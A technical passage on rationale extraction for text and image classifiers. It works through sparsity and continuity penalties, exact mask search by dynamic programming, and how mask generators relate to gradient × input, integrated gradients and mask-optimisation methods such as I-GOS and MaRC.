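Selecting two separate words in the middle of a text takes four switches, while selecting a single phrase takes two. With a penalty of 0.3 per token and 0.2 per switch, "wonderful" and "cheap" as separate words score $2.8 - 0.6 - 0.8 = 1.4$. Including the "and" between them adds a token penalty of 0.3 but removes two switches, so "wonderful and cheap" scores $2.8 - 0.9 - 0.4 = 1.5$ and becomes the best rationale. The generator includes "and" because it makes the selection unbroken, so its presence is not evidence that the classifier relies on the word.

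The phrase is the best rationale whenever the penalty per switch exceeds 0.15. Above 0.3, the best rationale also includes the full stop, because a phrase that reaches the end of the text has only one switch.

If the switch penalty is much higher than that, the only masks worth considering are the two with no switches, the empty mask and the full text. With a token penalty of 0.3, the empty mask is best once the switch penalty exceeds 1.6. With a token penalty of 0.1, the full text is best once the switch penalty exceeds 1.7.

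Guerreiro and Martins saw a similar instability in fusedmax, an attention method that pushes neighbouring words towards equal weights and does not control rationale length. On short film-review sentences, its rationales covered 60% of the text on average, but coverage varied from 14% to 100% across five training runs. Without the push towards equal weights, the same kind of attention gave coverage between 13% and 23%. The predictor was trained jointly, which may account for some of this spread.

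The penalties also scale differently with text length. In the 2019 form, each selected token adds $\lambda_1/K$ to the penalty, but each switch always adds $\lambda_2$. Beer reviews average 145 words, while the film reviews that Jain and colleagues use average 728. With the same settings, a switch is therefore penalized about five times as heavily relative to a token in the film reviews, so the rationales should have fewer, longer pieces. Jain and colleagues divide the number of switches by $K - 1$, which keeps the ratio between the switch and token penalties nearly constant.

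Guerreiro and Martins encourage continuity with a reward $r$ for every pair of neighbouring tokens that are both kept. A kept phrase of $n$ tokens contains $n - 1$ such pairs, so its total reward is $rn - r$. Except for phrases at either end of the text, this is equivalent to a reward of $r$ for every kept token and a penalty of $r/2$ for every switch between kept and dropped tokens. The reward therefore also favours longer rationales, but the hard budget in their method limits the length.

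### Finding the best mask exactly

If the tokens' contributions are additive, dynamic programming finds the best mask in a single pass through the text. This works because a switch between keeping and removing tokens depends only on two neighbouring tokens. At each token, the algorithm only has to store the best score so far if that token is kept and the best score so far if it is removed.

Let $a_k$ be the contribution of token $k$ and $s$ the cost of a switch. Write $A_k$ for the best score over the first $k$ tokens when the mask keeps token $k$, and $R_k$ for the best score when it removes token $k$. The starting values are $A_1 = a_1 - p$ and $R_1 = 0$, and after that

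$$A_k = a_k - p + \max(A_{k-1},\; R_{k-1} - s)$$

$$R_k = \max(R_{k-1},\; A_{k-1} - s)$$

For the review, with $p = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, this gives:

| Token | $a_k - p$ | $A_k$ (kept) | $R_k$ (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| service | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| slow | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| but | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| food | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| wonderful | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| and | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| cheap | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
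| full stop | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The larger number in the last row is 1.5, so the best mask removes the full stop. We recover the rest of the mask by tracing each maximum back to the value it came from. The 1.5 came from keeping "cheap", at 1.7 minus the switch penalty of 0.2. The value carried into "cheap" is 1.2 if "and" is kept and $1.3 - 0.2 = 1.1$ if "cheap" starts a new phrase, so the mask keeps "and". Tracing back further shows that it also keeps "wonderful" and removes the remaining four tokens.

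With a budget, the algorithm must also track how many tokens it has already selected. Guerreiro and Martins do this with a version of the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best sequence of states. Its running time grows with the product of the text length and the budget. Their scores are additive by design, because their generator gives each token a single number and the algorithm works with those numbers.

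The extra work can be worthwhile because a fixed penalty per token can't produce some rationale lengths. With a penalty of 0.25 per switch, a two-word rationale scores better than "wonderful" alone only if the penalty per token is below 0.3, and better than "wonderful and cheap" only if it is above 0.5. No value satisfies both conditions, so as the penalty per token falls, the best rationale jumps from one word to three. A budget of two tokens gives "wonderful" and "cheap" directly.

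### When continuity helps

The strictest continuity rule allows only one unbroken span. Guerreiro and Martins compared this with picking the highest-scoring words wherever they appear, at the same total length. On film reviews from IMDB, their REINFORCE model reached an average F1 score of 0.84 with scattered words and 0.65 with a single span. On news articles, the scores were 0.92 and 0.86.

Agreement with human annotations of beer reviews, by contrast, rose from 0.19 for scattered words to 0.35 for a span. Guerreiro and Martins point out that the annotators had marked whole sentences, so scattered words were bound to score badly. The gain is therefore weak evidence that a span explains the model better.

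The case for continuity also depends on the size of the units being selected. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) uses about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model receives the numbered paragraphs that state the facts of a case, predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicant claims were violated, and selects whole paragraphs as its rationale. For instance, a paragraph about a beating by police officers supports a claim of torture, but one about where the applicant was born supports no claim.

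Chalkidis and colleagues tested several penalties, including the 2019 form of the sparsity penalty, applied to each case separately, and a continuity penalty on switches between paragraphs. The continuity penalty did not help, which they had expected because each paragraph makes sense by itself. A reader may struggle with isolated words but can follow the second and ninth paragraphs of a case without those in between.

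For court cases, researchers can also base the sparsity target on data by counting the paragraphs that judges cite in their decisions. The judges cited 24% of the paragraphs in the training cases and 31% in the test cases, so even a target based on real citations can be several percentage points off for new cases. The model in this study learned to select rationales and predict together, so the result is about which rationales are useful, not how to explain a frozen classifier.

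### How short a rationale can be

Shen and colleagues trained LimitedInk at five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed people only the rationales, replacing the other words with ellipses. Readers guessed whether each review was positive or negative. For comparison, other readers saw randomly chosen text of the same length. The study had 110 participants, and nobody saw the same review twice.

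When the rationales contained 10% of each review's tokens, readers guessed correctly 61% of the time from them and 63% from the random text. The two-point gap is too small to suggest that random text is better, but the model's selection clearly didn't help. The rationales weren't tiny, at about 73 tokens each if the sampled reviews had the dataset's average length of 728.

Longer rationales did better. At 40% of the text, the F1 scores for recognising negative and positive reviews were 0.80 and 0.81 with LimitedInk, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 with random text. Accuracy began to level off at around this length, whereas earlier work on the same reviews mostly used 10% to 30%.

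Very short rationales also made predictions worse. A classifier that read the full film reviews had an F1 score of 0.91, and LimitedInk reached 0.90 with half the text. A model that minimised the length of its rationales reached 0.79.

Shen and colleagues tested people on only one dataset and one model, so 40% isn't a general recommendation. They also measured how well readers could guess a label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

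Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, asked how little input a frozen classifier needs. They worked with scans of tissue samples, which software cuts into small square tiles. The classifiers learn from one label per scan, not from labels on the tiles. They tested seven such classifiers on 1,043 lung cancer scans, 1,126 breast cancer scans and 10,615 prostate scans.

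FOCI is a small selector trained for each frozen classifier. During training, its main version keeps exactly 32 tiles of each scan and uses a straight-through estimator. The loss function rewards a high probability for the true diagnosis from the kept tiles and a low one from the remaining tiles, with a small penalty for kept tiles that lie far apart.

To measure the result, they revealed up to 256 tiles one at a time, in the selector's order of preference, and counted how many the classifier needed to give the true diagnosis at least 90% probability. They then repeated this with the classifier's own ranking, usually its attention scores. TransMIL has no such scores, so they used a substitute. The table gives the average number of tiles with the classifier's ranking and then with FOCI's, over three training runs and counting only scans that reached 90%.

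| Classifier | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 7.3 → 3.2 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 16.5 → 10.6 |
| ACMIL | 6.1 → 1.8 | 3.4 → 2.3 | 4.8 → 3.1 |
| ABMIL | 2.7 → 1.5 | 1.1 → 3.2 | 4.1 → 5.4 |
| CLAM-SB | 2.1 → 1.6 | 1.2 → 4.2 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| AttriMIL | 3.2 → 2.2 | 3.5 → 6.8 | 3.3 → 4.4 |
| ASMIL | 1.4 → 4.2 | 15.8 → 12.8 | 11.2 → 27.4 |
| MHIM-MIL | 2.8 → 3.6 | 12.2 → 14.9 | 5.3 → 6.3 |

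The number of tiles fell in 11 of the 21 combinations and rose in 10. Only TransMIL and ACMIL improved on all three collections. ABMIL and CLAM-SB already needed barely more than one tile for breast scans, so a selector could barely reduce the number there. The results also varied a lot between training runs. For CLAM-SB on breast scans, the average was 4.2 tiles, with a standard deviation of 3.9.

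FOCI trains towards the true diagnosis, so it could pick tiles that correct the classifier's mistakes. Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement for TransMIL using the classifier's predicted class instead of the true diagnosis, and FOCI again reduced the number of tiles on all three collections. This makes it less likely that corrected mistakes explain the improvement.

Jung and colleagues also tried a version with fractional masks and a flat penalty per tile instead of a fixed count. On lung scans with TransMIL, this version needed 8.0 tiles, compared with 7.3 for the classifier's own ranking. They attribute the worse result to the mismatch between fractional masks in training and whole tiles in testing. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a flat penalty is worse than a fixed count when both use hard masks.

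When Jung and colleagues removed the penalty for distance between tiles, the share of lung scans that reached 90% probability fell from 90% to 20%. Removing either of the other two main parts of the loss function reduced it to about a third. They treat the distance penalty as a way to stabilise training, and don't take the result to mean that the relevant tissue must lie in one place.

Random selections also did surprisingly well when Jung and colleagues gave TransMIL only 32 tiles per scan. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random scan of one class above a random scan of the other.

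| Input to TransMIL | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 0.974 | 0.907 | 0.989 |
| 32 random tiles | 0.969 | 0.881 | 0.931 |
| 32 tiles chosen by FOCI | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.945 |

For lung scans, the random tiles preserved the classification better than the chosen ones. Deleting FOCI's 32 highest-ranked tiles from these scans lowered the probability of the true diagnosis by only 0.013 on average, so the remaining tiles must contain nearly the same evidence. When evidence is this redundant, many short selections can reproduce the classifier's output, and a sparsity penalty does not favor the one that most influenced the output on the full input.

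## How the generated rationale relates to gradient-based saliency

A generator must balance the penalty for selecting each token against the token's effect on the logit. In POST-EXP, which uses straight-through training, the only training signal about that effect is a derivative, which is the link to gradient-based saliency.

### The signal a generator learns from

Write $h_k(m)$ for the rate at which the logit changes with token $k$'s mask value, which backpropagation computes at every training step:

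$$h_k(m) = \frac{\partial f_c(m \odot x)}{\partial m_k} = x_k^\top\, \nabla_k f_c(m \odot x)$$

where $\nabla_k$ is the gradient with respect to the vector at position $k$. When every mask value is 1, $h_k$ is exactly gradient × input for the full text. For any other mask, the gradient still multiplies the token's original vector $x_k$, so removed tokens get a signal too and can come back.

Suppose each kept token costs $p$ and there is no continuity penalty. The objective for one text is $f_c(m \odot x) - p\sum_k m_k$, and its gradient with respect to the generator's weights is

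$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,h_k(m) - p\,\big]\, \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial \theta_c}$$

The bracketed term is gradient × input, computed at the masked text, minus the penalty for keeping the token. The update pushes the token's mask value up if this term is positive and down if it is negative. The other factor is the derivative of that mask value with respect to the generator's weights. (Straight-through training uses the derivative of the token's score instead of its hard mask value.) All tokens in all texts share these weights, so an update that raises the mask value of "wonderful" in one review will usually raise it in others.

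Saliency computes $h_k$ once, at the full text, whereas training a generator uses it thousands of times, at changing masks, and stores the result in the generator's weights.

### When the logit is linear in the mask

Suppose that the logit has the form

$$f_c(m \odot x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k s_k$$

Then gradient × input gives token $k$ the same score, $h_k(m) = s_k$, for every mask $m$. The objective becomes $b + \sum_k m_k (s_k - p)$. Each token the mask keeps adds $s_k - p$, so the best rationale consists of exactly the tokens whose gradient × input score exceeds $p$.

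In the review "Service slow but food wonderful and cheap", the gradient × input scores are 2.0 for "wonderful" and 0.8 for "cheap". With a penalty of 0.3 per selected token, only these two tokens are above the threshold. If there is also a continuity penalty, dynamic programming on the same scores finds the best mask. Such a classifier doesn't need a generator, since one backward pass and a threshold give the same rationale.

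The 2019 penalty sets a target share $\alpha$ of tokens to keep, instead of adding a fixed amount for each token kept. If all texts have the same length and the penalty weight is large, the best masks keep the tokens with the highest gradient × input across all texts combined, up to a share of $\alpha$.

Multiplying the gradient by the input is essential here. If a classifier adds up the word vectors and computes $f_c = b + w^\top \sum_k x_k$, the gradient at every position is the same vector $w$. A map of plain gradients is therefore identical for "wonderful", "slow" and the full stop, and only the product $w^\top x_k$ distinguishes them.

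Chang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the connection, but Li and colleagues score words by the absolute value of the gradient alone. For the summing classifier, that score gives no information about which words matter. Even the absolute value of gradient × input would give the wrong ranking, because "slow", at −1.5, would outrank "cheap" in the rationale for the positive class. The claimed close relation therefore holds for signed gradient × input, but much less for Li and colleagues' maps.

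Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain how the gradient differs from the product of gradient and input. Someone puts $100,000 ($x_1$) into the first investment and $1,000 ($x_2$) into the second, and their capital in ten years will be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar should go into the second investment. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. They call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. A generator that could keep only one investment would keep the first, so its choice agrees with the product.

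Some real text classifiers are close to linear. When Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network on IMDB film reviews, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the other methods they compared all gave equivalent results. They concluded that each word contributed to the network's output almost independently of its context.

### Integrated gradients and the cube of masks

Masks with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube that has one dimension per token. The hard masks are its corners. Gradient × input uses the slopes at the corner where every token is present. If we average the slopes along the diagonal from the empty corner to the full one, we get

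$$\int_0^1 h_k(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha = x_k^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_k f_c(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

The right-hand side is the definition of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero vectors. So all three methods use the same derivative, evaluated at different points. Gradient × input evaluates it at the full text, integrated gradients averages it along the diagonal, and a generator evaluates it at its current output mask.

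The finished rationale has a closer connection to gradient-based saliency. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the straight line is one of many paths from the empty input to the full one. Any path along which the values only rise gives scores that add up to the same total, $f_c(x) - f_c(0)$. If a path brings in all the rationale's tokens before the others, the scores of the rationale's tokens add up to $f_c(m \odot x) - f_c(0)$. The generator maximises this quantity, apart from the penalty and a constant, so in effect it chooses the path that gives its selected tokens the highest total score.

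Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. A generator has no such guarantee and can give all the credit to one of two interchangeable words.

Generators that sample hard masks at random follow a different average. The derivative of the expected logit with respect to a token's keep-probability is the average gain from adding that token to a random selection of the others. If every other token has the same keep-probability $q$, averaging this gain over $q$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose each token arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When a token arrives at time $q$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $q$. Averaging over $q$ therefore gives the token's average gain over all orders of arrival, which is the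 definition of the Shapley value.

### Three pairs of words

In most classifiers, a word's effect depends on the other words. Three small examples show how the methods then give different results. In each, a word has the value 1 when fully present and 0 when the mask removes it, and each kept word incurs a penalty of $p = 0.3$.

- In the OR example, the positive logit is $\min(1, a + b)$. Either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for the full score, and having both adds nothing.
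- In the AND example, the negative logit is $ab$. "Never" and "again" count only when they occur together.
- In the "not bad" example, the negative logit is $2 \cdot \text{bad} - 3 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{bad}$. "Bad" alone scores 2, and adding "not" brings the score down to −1.

| Example | Full logit | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Best rationale | Its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
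| OR | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Either word alone | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both words | 1 |
| "Not bad", negative class | −1 | bad −1, not −3 | bad 0.5, not −1.5 | "Bad" alone | 2 |

The OR example has the same flat stretch as the one-variable function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to motivate integrated gradients, so the gradient is again zero at the full text and averages 0.5 along the diagonal. If the engineer kept every word that scores above the per-word penalty, gradient × input would select no words and integrated gradients would select both, while the best mask keeps one.

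When two words are interchangeable, the objective doesn't determine which one the generator keeps, so two training runs could highlight different words. A word's absence from the rationale therefore doesn't show that it had no value. Fractional masks make the choice even less definite, because keeping half of each word gives the same score and the same penalty as keeping one word whole.

A different objective would keep both "wonderful" and "superb". *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) gives a general objective with one term for the classifier's output on the part the mask keeps and another for its output on the part it removes. POST-EXP has only the first term. If we also subtract the logit of the removed part, keeping "wonderful" alone gives a total of −0.3, because "superb" is in the removed part and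 the two logits cancel. Keeping both words gives $1 - 0 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The extra term's training signal is again gradient × input, with the gradient taken at the removed part.

In the AND example, keeping both words gives $1 - 2p$, which beats the empty mask whenever the per-word penalty $p$ is below 0.5. Integrated gradients give each word a score of 0.5, which matches this threshold. Gradient × input gives each word a score of 1, which is too high, because removing either word loses the whole logit and the two scores together count that loss twice. At $p = 0.7$, a rule based on gradient × input would still keep both words, for a net score of −0.4.

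The AND example also shows how training can fail. When the mask is empty, the slope for "never" is the current mask value of "again", which is 0, and the same holds in reverse. After subtracting the penalty of 0.3 per word, both words get a signal of −0.3, so the generator keeps neither, although keeping both would be better. If the generator instead samples each word with probability 0.5, the expected gain from each is 0.5, the signal is 0.2, and both probabilities rise.

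Integrated gradients don't always divide the credit equally, even among words that are jointly necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller one along the straight path, so integrated gradients give it all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. They regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective. A generator that produces a hard mask has to keep both inputs or neither, because removing either one reduces the output to zero.

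For the full phrase "not bad", gradient × input correctly gives both words negative scores for the negative-class logit. "Bad" gets a negative score because adding a little more of it strengthens the negated phrase as a whole. When the gradient is averaged over the diagonal, where "not" is partly absent, "bad" gets a positive score of 0.5. The generator removes "not" entirely, which raises the logit from −1 to 2.

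The disagreement depends on how strong the interaction is. If the coefficient is −1 instead of −3, gradient × input gives "bad" a score of 1, integrated gradients give it 1.5, and both give "not" a negative score. All three methods then select "bad". The weaker interaction may be closer to how some real networks behave. Li and colleagues plotted their sentiment models' representations of short phrases and found "not bad" nearer to the negative words than to the positive ones.

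The methods give different results because they compute different things. Gradient × input measures how the logit responds to a small change in one word with the rest of the text fixed. Integrated gradients divide the difference in logit between the full and the empty text among the words. The generator looks for a small subset of words that scores highly by itself. If the engineer asks why the classifier did not label "not bad" negative, the most useful number is the −3 for "not", a word that the generator's rationale for the negative class leaves out.

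### Why one score per word is not enough

Ancona and colleagues make the difficulty precise with a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their scores sum to the drop in output when those features are removed together. A method that satisfied it for every $n$ would predict the classifier's logit under every possible mask, so the best rationale could be found by adding up scores.

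In the "not bad" example, gradient × input scores match the effect of removing either word alone, but not both together. Removing "bad" changes the logit from −1 to 0, and removing "not" changes it from −1 to 2. These are drops of −1 and −3, the same as the scores. Removing both words changes the logit from −1 to 0, a drop of −1, but the scores add up to −4. The integrated gradients scores, 0.5 and −1.5, add up to the correct −1 for removing both words, but neither matches the drop from removing its word alone.

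Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods agree. This is because $K$ scores can't describe how a logit varies over $2^K$ masks when words interact.

In one test of attribution methods, researchers removed 100 random sets of features of a given size from each input and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and integrated gradients did better for larger sets. However, the largest sets contained about 80% of the features, while a rationale that keeps 10% of a text removes 90%. A generator also searches for unusual masks that produce especially high logits, whereas the test removed features at random.

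Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods in a common form. Each method fits a linear model to the classifier on inputs near the one under study. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and in how they measure the error of the fit:

- Integrated gradients multiply the whole input by one random number between 0 and 1, and match the slopes of the linear model to the classifier's slopes.
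- Gradient × input does the same with numbers only just below 1.
- LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off at random and match the outputs themselves. They differ in how much weight they give to each mask.
- Occlusion also matches outputs, but for single features.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients never run the classifier on a text like a rationale, in which some words are missing and the others are intact.

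Fitting to masks helps, but doesn't remove the problem. The four masks of "not bad" have logits of 0 for the empty text, 2 for "bad", 0 for "not" and −1 for both words. A least-squares linear fit to these values, with a constant term, gives "bad" a score of 0.5 and "not" a score of −1.5, the same as integrated gradients. It correctly ranks "bad" alone as the best mask, but predicts a logit of 1.25 instead of 2. Its predictions for the other three masks are also off by 0.75.

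Han and colleagues prove a general result that they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If an explanation fits the classifier well on one set of nearby inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least the distance between the classifier and the best linear model. It therefore makes sense to look for the best explanation only after deciding which inputs it should describe.

Mask generators are not among the eight methods. A generator searches the same masks as LIME and KernelSHAP, but it looks for the mask with the best score instead of fitting a model to all of them. The resulting rationale therefore doesn't describe the other masks. Even the best possible rationale for a text can contain no information about how the classifier's output would change if an omitted word, such as "not", were restored.

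Han and colleagues appear to disagree with Ancona and colleagues about whether to multiply by the input. Han and colleagues require that an explanation of a linear model return the model's weights, so for continuous data they recommend plain gradients, or integrated gradients without the final multiplication. Ancona and colleagues consider the multiplication essential for measuring a feature's contribution. The choice makes no difference for masks, because if we treat the mask as the classifier's input, the full text is a list of ones, and multiplying a weight by one leaves it unchanged.

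The earlier example of $3m - 2m^2$ showed that slopes can be misleading for hard masks. Han and colleagues use a more extreme example, a function made of sine waves. Suppose a word contributes $\sin(2\pi m)$ to the logit. Its contribution is 0 whether the mask keeps or removes it, so adding it to a rationale has no benefit. But the slope is about 6.3 at both $m = 0$ and $m = 1$, so straight-through training would add the word and incur the penalty for including it. Integrated gradients give the correct score of 0.

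Researchers often smooth gradients to make them more readable, which creates a similar gap. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that such methods explain a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. They measure how much fine detail an explanation contains, and call the difference between the original and smoothed networks the explanation gap.

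That analysis covers gradient-based explanations of image classifiers, but the idea also applies to generators that sample masks. Such a generator learns from a logit averaged over many masks, which is smoother than the logit itself. The engineer can still check the single hard mask it outputs by running the frozen classifier on the input with that mask applied.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to argue that a single local explanation contains no information about a classifier's decision function unless one assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Linearity in the mask is one such assumption. If it holds, thresholding gradient × input is enough to produce the rationale. Otherwise, both saliency maps and rationales reveal little about the effect of untested masks.

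### Local gradients and the losing class

Chang and colleagues did not rely on gradients to produce class-wise rationales because, when an input is far from a class, "the local gradient or perturbation probe can be very inaccurate". They cite the 2016 paper that introduced LIME for this claim. If they are right, saliency should be least reliable for counterfactual rationales, such as the complaints in a positive review.

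The algebra suggests that the distance between the full text and the rationale also matters. Suppose words interact only in pairs, as in "not bad". Gradient × input then predicts the effect of removing any single word exactly. When the mask removes several words, the prediction is off by one interaction term for each pair of removed words. For example, gradient × input computed on "not bad" predicts a negative logit of 3 for the empty text, but the true value is 0.

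A rationale that keeps 15 words of a 145-word review removes 130 words, which form 8,385 pairs. Most of these pairs may not interact, but there are just as many for the winning class as for the losing one, so gradient × input can be inaccurate about short rationales for either class.

There is still reason to expect gradient × input to do worse for the losing class, because evidence for that class often occurs inside a negation or concession that reverses its effect, and a gradient computed at the full text includes that reversal. Suppose the positive logit for "not bad" is the negative logit with its sign reversed, $3 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{bad} - 2 \cdot \text{bad}$. For the positive class, gradient × input scores "bad" 1 and "not" 3, so it keeps both words, which is the best rationale. For the negative class, both scores change sign, so it keeps nothing and misses "bad", even though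 the interaction is equally strong for both classes.

Integrated gradients have the opposite problem here. They correctly identify "bad" for the negative class, but for the positive class they score "bad" at −0.5 and "not" at 1.5. The resulting rationale is "not" alone, which has a logit of 0. This is only a toy example, but it means the 2019 objection to local gradients can't be extended to every gradient-based method without further evidence.

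A generator trained by backpropagation also depends on local gradients, but it has the advantage of recomputing them as the mask changes. Suppose the mask for the negative class starts with both words of "not bad". The signals are −1.3 for "bad" and −3.3 for "not", so both scores fall. If "not" drops out first, the signal for "bad" rises to 1.7 and "bad" stays in. If "bad" drops out first, "not" also drops out because its signal is still −0.3, and "bad" then returns with a signal of 1.7. In both cases, training arrives at "bad" alone, the rationale that the gradient at the full text did not identify.

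The 2019 experiments don't test the claim directly. Their baselines are POST-EXP and the model of Lei and colleagues, and neither is a saliency map.

### Steering a mask with integrated gradients

Following local gradients doesn't always lead to the best mask, as the empty start in the AND example showed. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, tried to avoid this problem by using integrated gradients to choose the direction of each step. Their method, I-GOS, optimises a separate mask for each image rather than training a generator.

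I-GOS searches for the smallest region whose removal most reduces a class's score. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, and 0 replaces it with the pixel from a heavily blurred copy of the image. The objective is the sum of the class score, a penalty on the amount removed, and a total-variation penalty that keeps the mask smooth. Unlike POST-EXP, I-GOS therefore minimises the score and penalises removal.

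The OR example is a trap for this objective. With both words present, removing a little of either one doesn't lower the logit, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't start. But Qi and colleagues know in advance roughly where the class score is lowest, because the fully blurred image contains almost no evidence. At each step they therefore average the gradient over about 20 points between the current mask and the all-zero mask:

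$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f_c\big(\Phi(I_0, \tfrac{s}{S} M)\big)}{\partial M}$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $I_0$ the image, $\Phi$ the operation that blends the image with its blurred copy, and $S$ the number of points. In the OR example, this average is about 0.5 per word, which is enough to start removing both words. The penalties keep their ordinary gradients and prevent the mask from reaching zero.

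Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with ordinary gradient descent on the same objective, using VGG19 and masks of 28 by 28 cells. I-GOS reached a lower loss at all three penalty settings (0.22 against 0.33, 0.37 against 0.49, and 0.61 against 0.68). It also needed fewer steps. On another classifier, ResNet50, it ran for at most 15 steps and took 5.7 seconds per image, compared with up to 500 steps and 14.7 seconds for ordinary mask optimisation.

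These gains may not come entirely from integrated gradients, because I-GOS also adds noise to the image and searches for a good step size. Qi and colleagues tested the method without each of those additions, but they did not test it with plain gradients and everything else unchanged. They have no proof that the method converges, and they report that it sometimes stops at a local optimum. They prove that for a quadratic function whose minimum is at the baseline, the averaged gradient points in the same direction as the plain one, so averaging can help only with more irregular functions, such as those with flat regions.

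A generator could use the same idea in reverse by averaging the gradient between its current mask and the full text. In the AND example, each word would then get a signal of $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ at the empty mask, and the generator would add both. This works because the full text has the highest logit of any mask in that example.

For a losing class, the full text is a poor target. The negative-class logit for "not bad" is −1 with both words present and 0 with neither. With a penalty of 1 per word, the best rationale is "bad" alone, which has a net score of 1. But the averaged signal for "bad" from an empty mask is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the word is excluded. The plain gradient at the empty mask gives a signal of $2 - 1 = 1$, so the word is included.

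Qi and colleagues observed that optimisation-based methods, including their own I-GOS, usually do badly when the classifier's confidence in the class is below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. This is some evidence that optimising a mask doesn't by itself solve the problem of classes far from the input. It isn't conclusive for rationale generators, because I-GOS is designed to lower a score, which in these cases is already near its minimum, while a generator for a losing class is meant to raise a score that can still rise a lot.

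## One trained generator or a fresh optimisation for each input

I-GOS searches for a new mask for every image, while POST-EXP trains a generator that outputs masks for many texts. Both approaches can use the same objective and gradients, but the choice between them affects how much computation is needed and which rationale the engineer gets.

### Optimising one mask at a time

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) is the usual reference for mask optimisation on images. Like I-GOS, their method uses gradient descent on the mask of a single image to find a small region whose removal lowers the class score. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, say that such a search normally takes more than 100 steps per image and that the masks overfit to the image. Preventing the overfitting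 requires a strong smoothness penalty, which blurs the masks.

Fong and Vedaldi distinguished a deletion game, where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification, from a preservation game, where the goal is to find the smallest region that supports the classification on its own. POST-EXP uses only the preservation game.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, play both games at once, on text as well as images. Their method, MaRC, blends each word's vector with a neutral replacement $b$, for which they use the padding token that fills up short inputs:

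$$\Phi(x, m) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b$$

It then minimises

$$-\log p_c(\Phi(x,m)) + \log p_c(\Phi(x,1-m)) + \alpha\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} m_k\Big)^2 - \beta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log\rho_k$$

The first two terms reward masks for which the classifier gives the class a high probability from the kept words and a low probability from the removed words. The third term is a sparsity penalty on the squared share of text kept, so an extra word adds five times as much to the penalty when the mask keeps 50% of the text as when it keeps 10%.

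The last term replaces the continuity penalty. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\rho_i$, and its weight spreads to its neighbours:

$$m_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \exp\big(-(i-j)^2/\rho_i\big)\Big)$$

Suppose "wonderful" in the restaurant review has a weight of 3 and a width of 2, and the words around it have weights of −1 and negligible widths. The mask value of "wonderful" is 0.95. Its immediate neighbours, "was" and "and", get 0.69 instead of the 0.27 their own weights would give them, and the words two places away get 0.36. The objective rewards large widths but doesn't require them, so a rationale can still end sharply where the evidence ends.

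Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier. They kept only the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the words, measured the average fall in the probability of the true class, and then repeated the test with those words removed instead. Keeping the top words lowered the probability by 0.028, and removing them lowered it by 0.518. Without the removed-words term in the objective, removing the top words lowered it by only 0.304, and agreement with human annotations fell from an F1 score of 0.473 to 0.396. Optimising for deletion as well as preservation therefore helped on this task.

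Estimated Shapley values did better than MaRC on both measures (−0.015 and 0.728), but Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the estimation method closely resembles the test. MaRC agreed most closely with human annotations, which is evidence of plausibility, though that agreement may not carry over to other texts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies MaRC to cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

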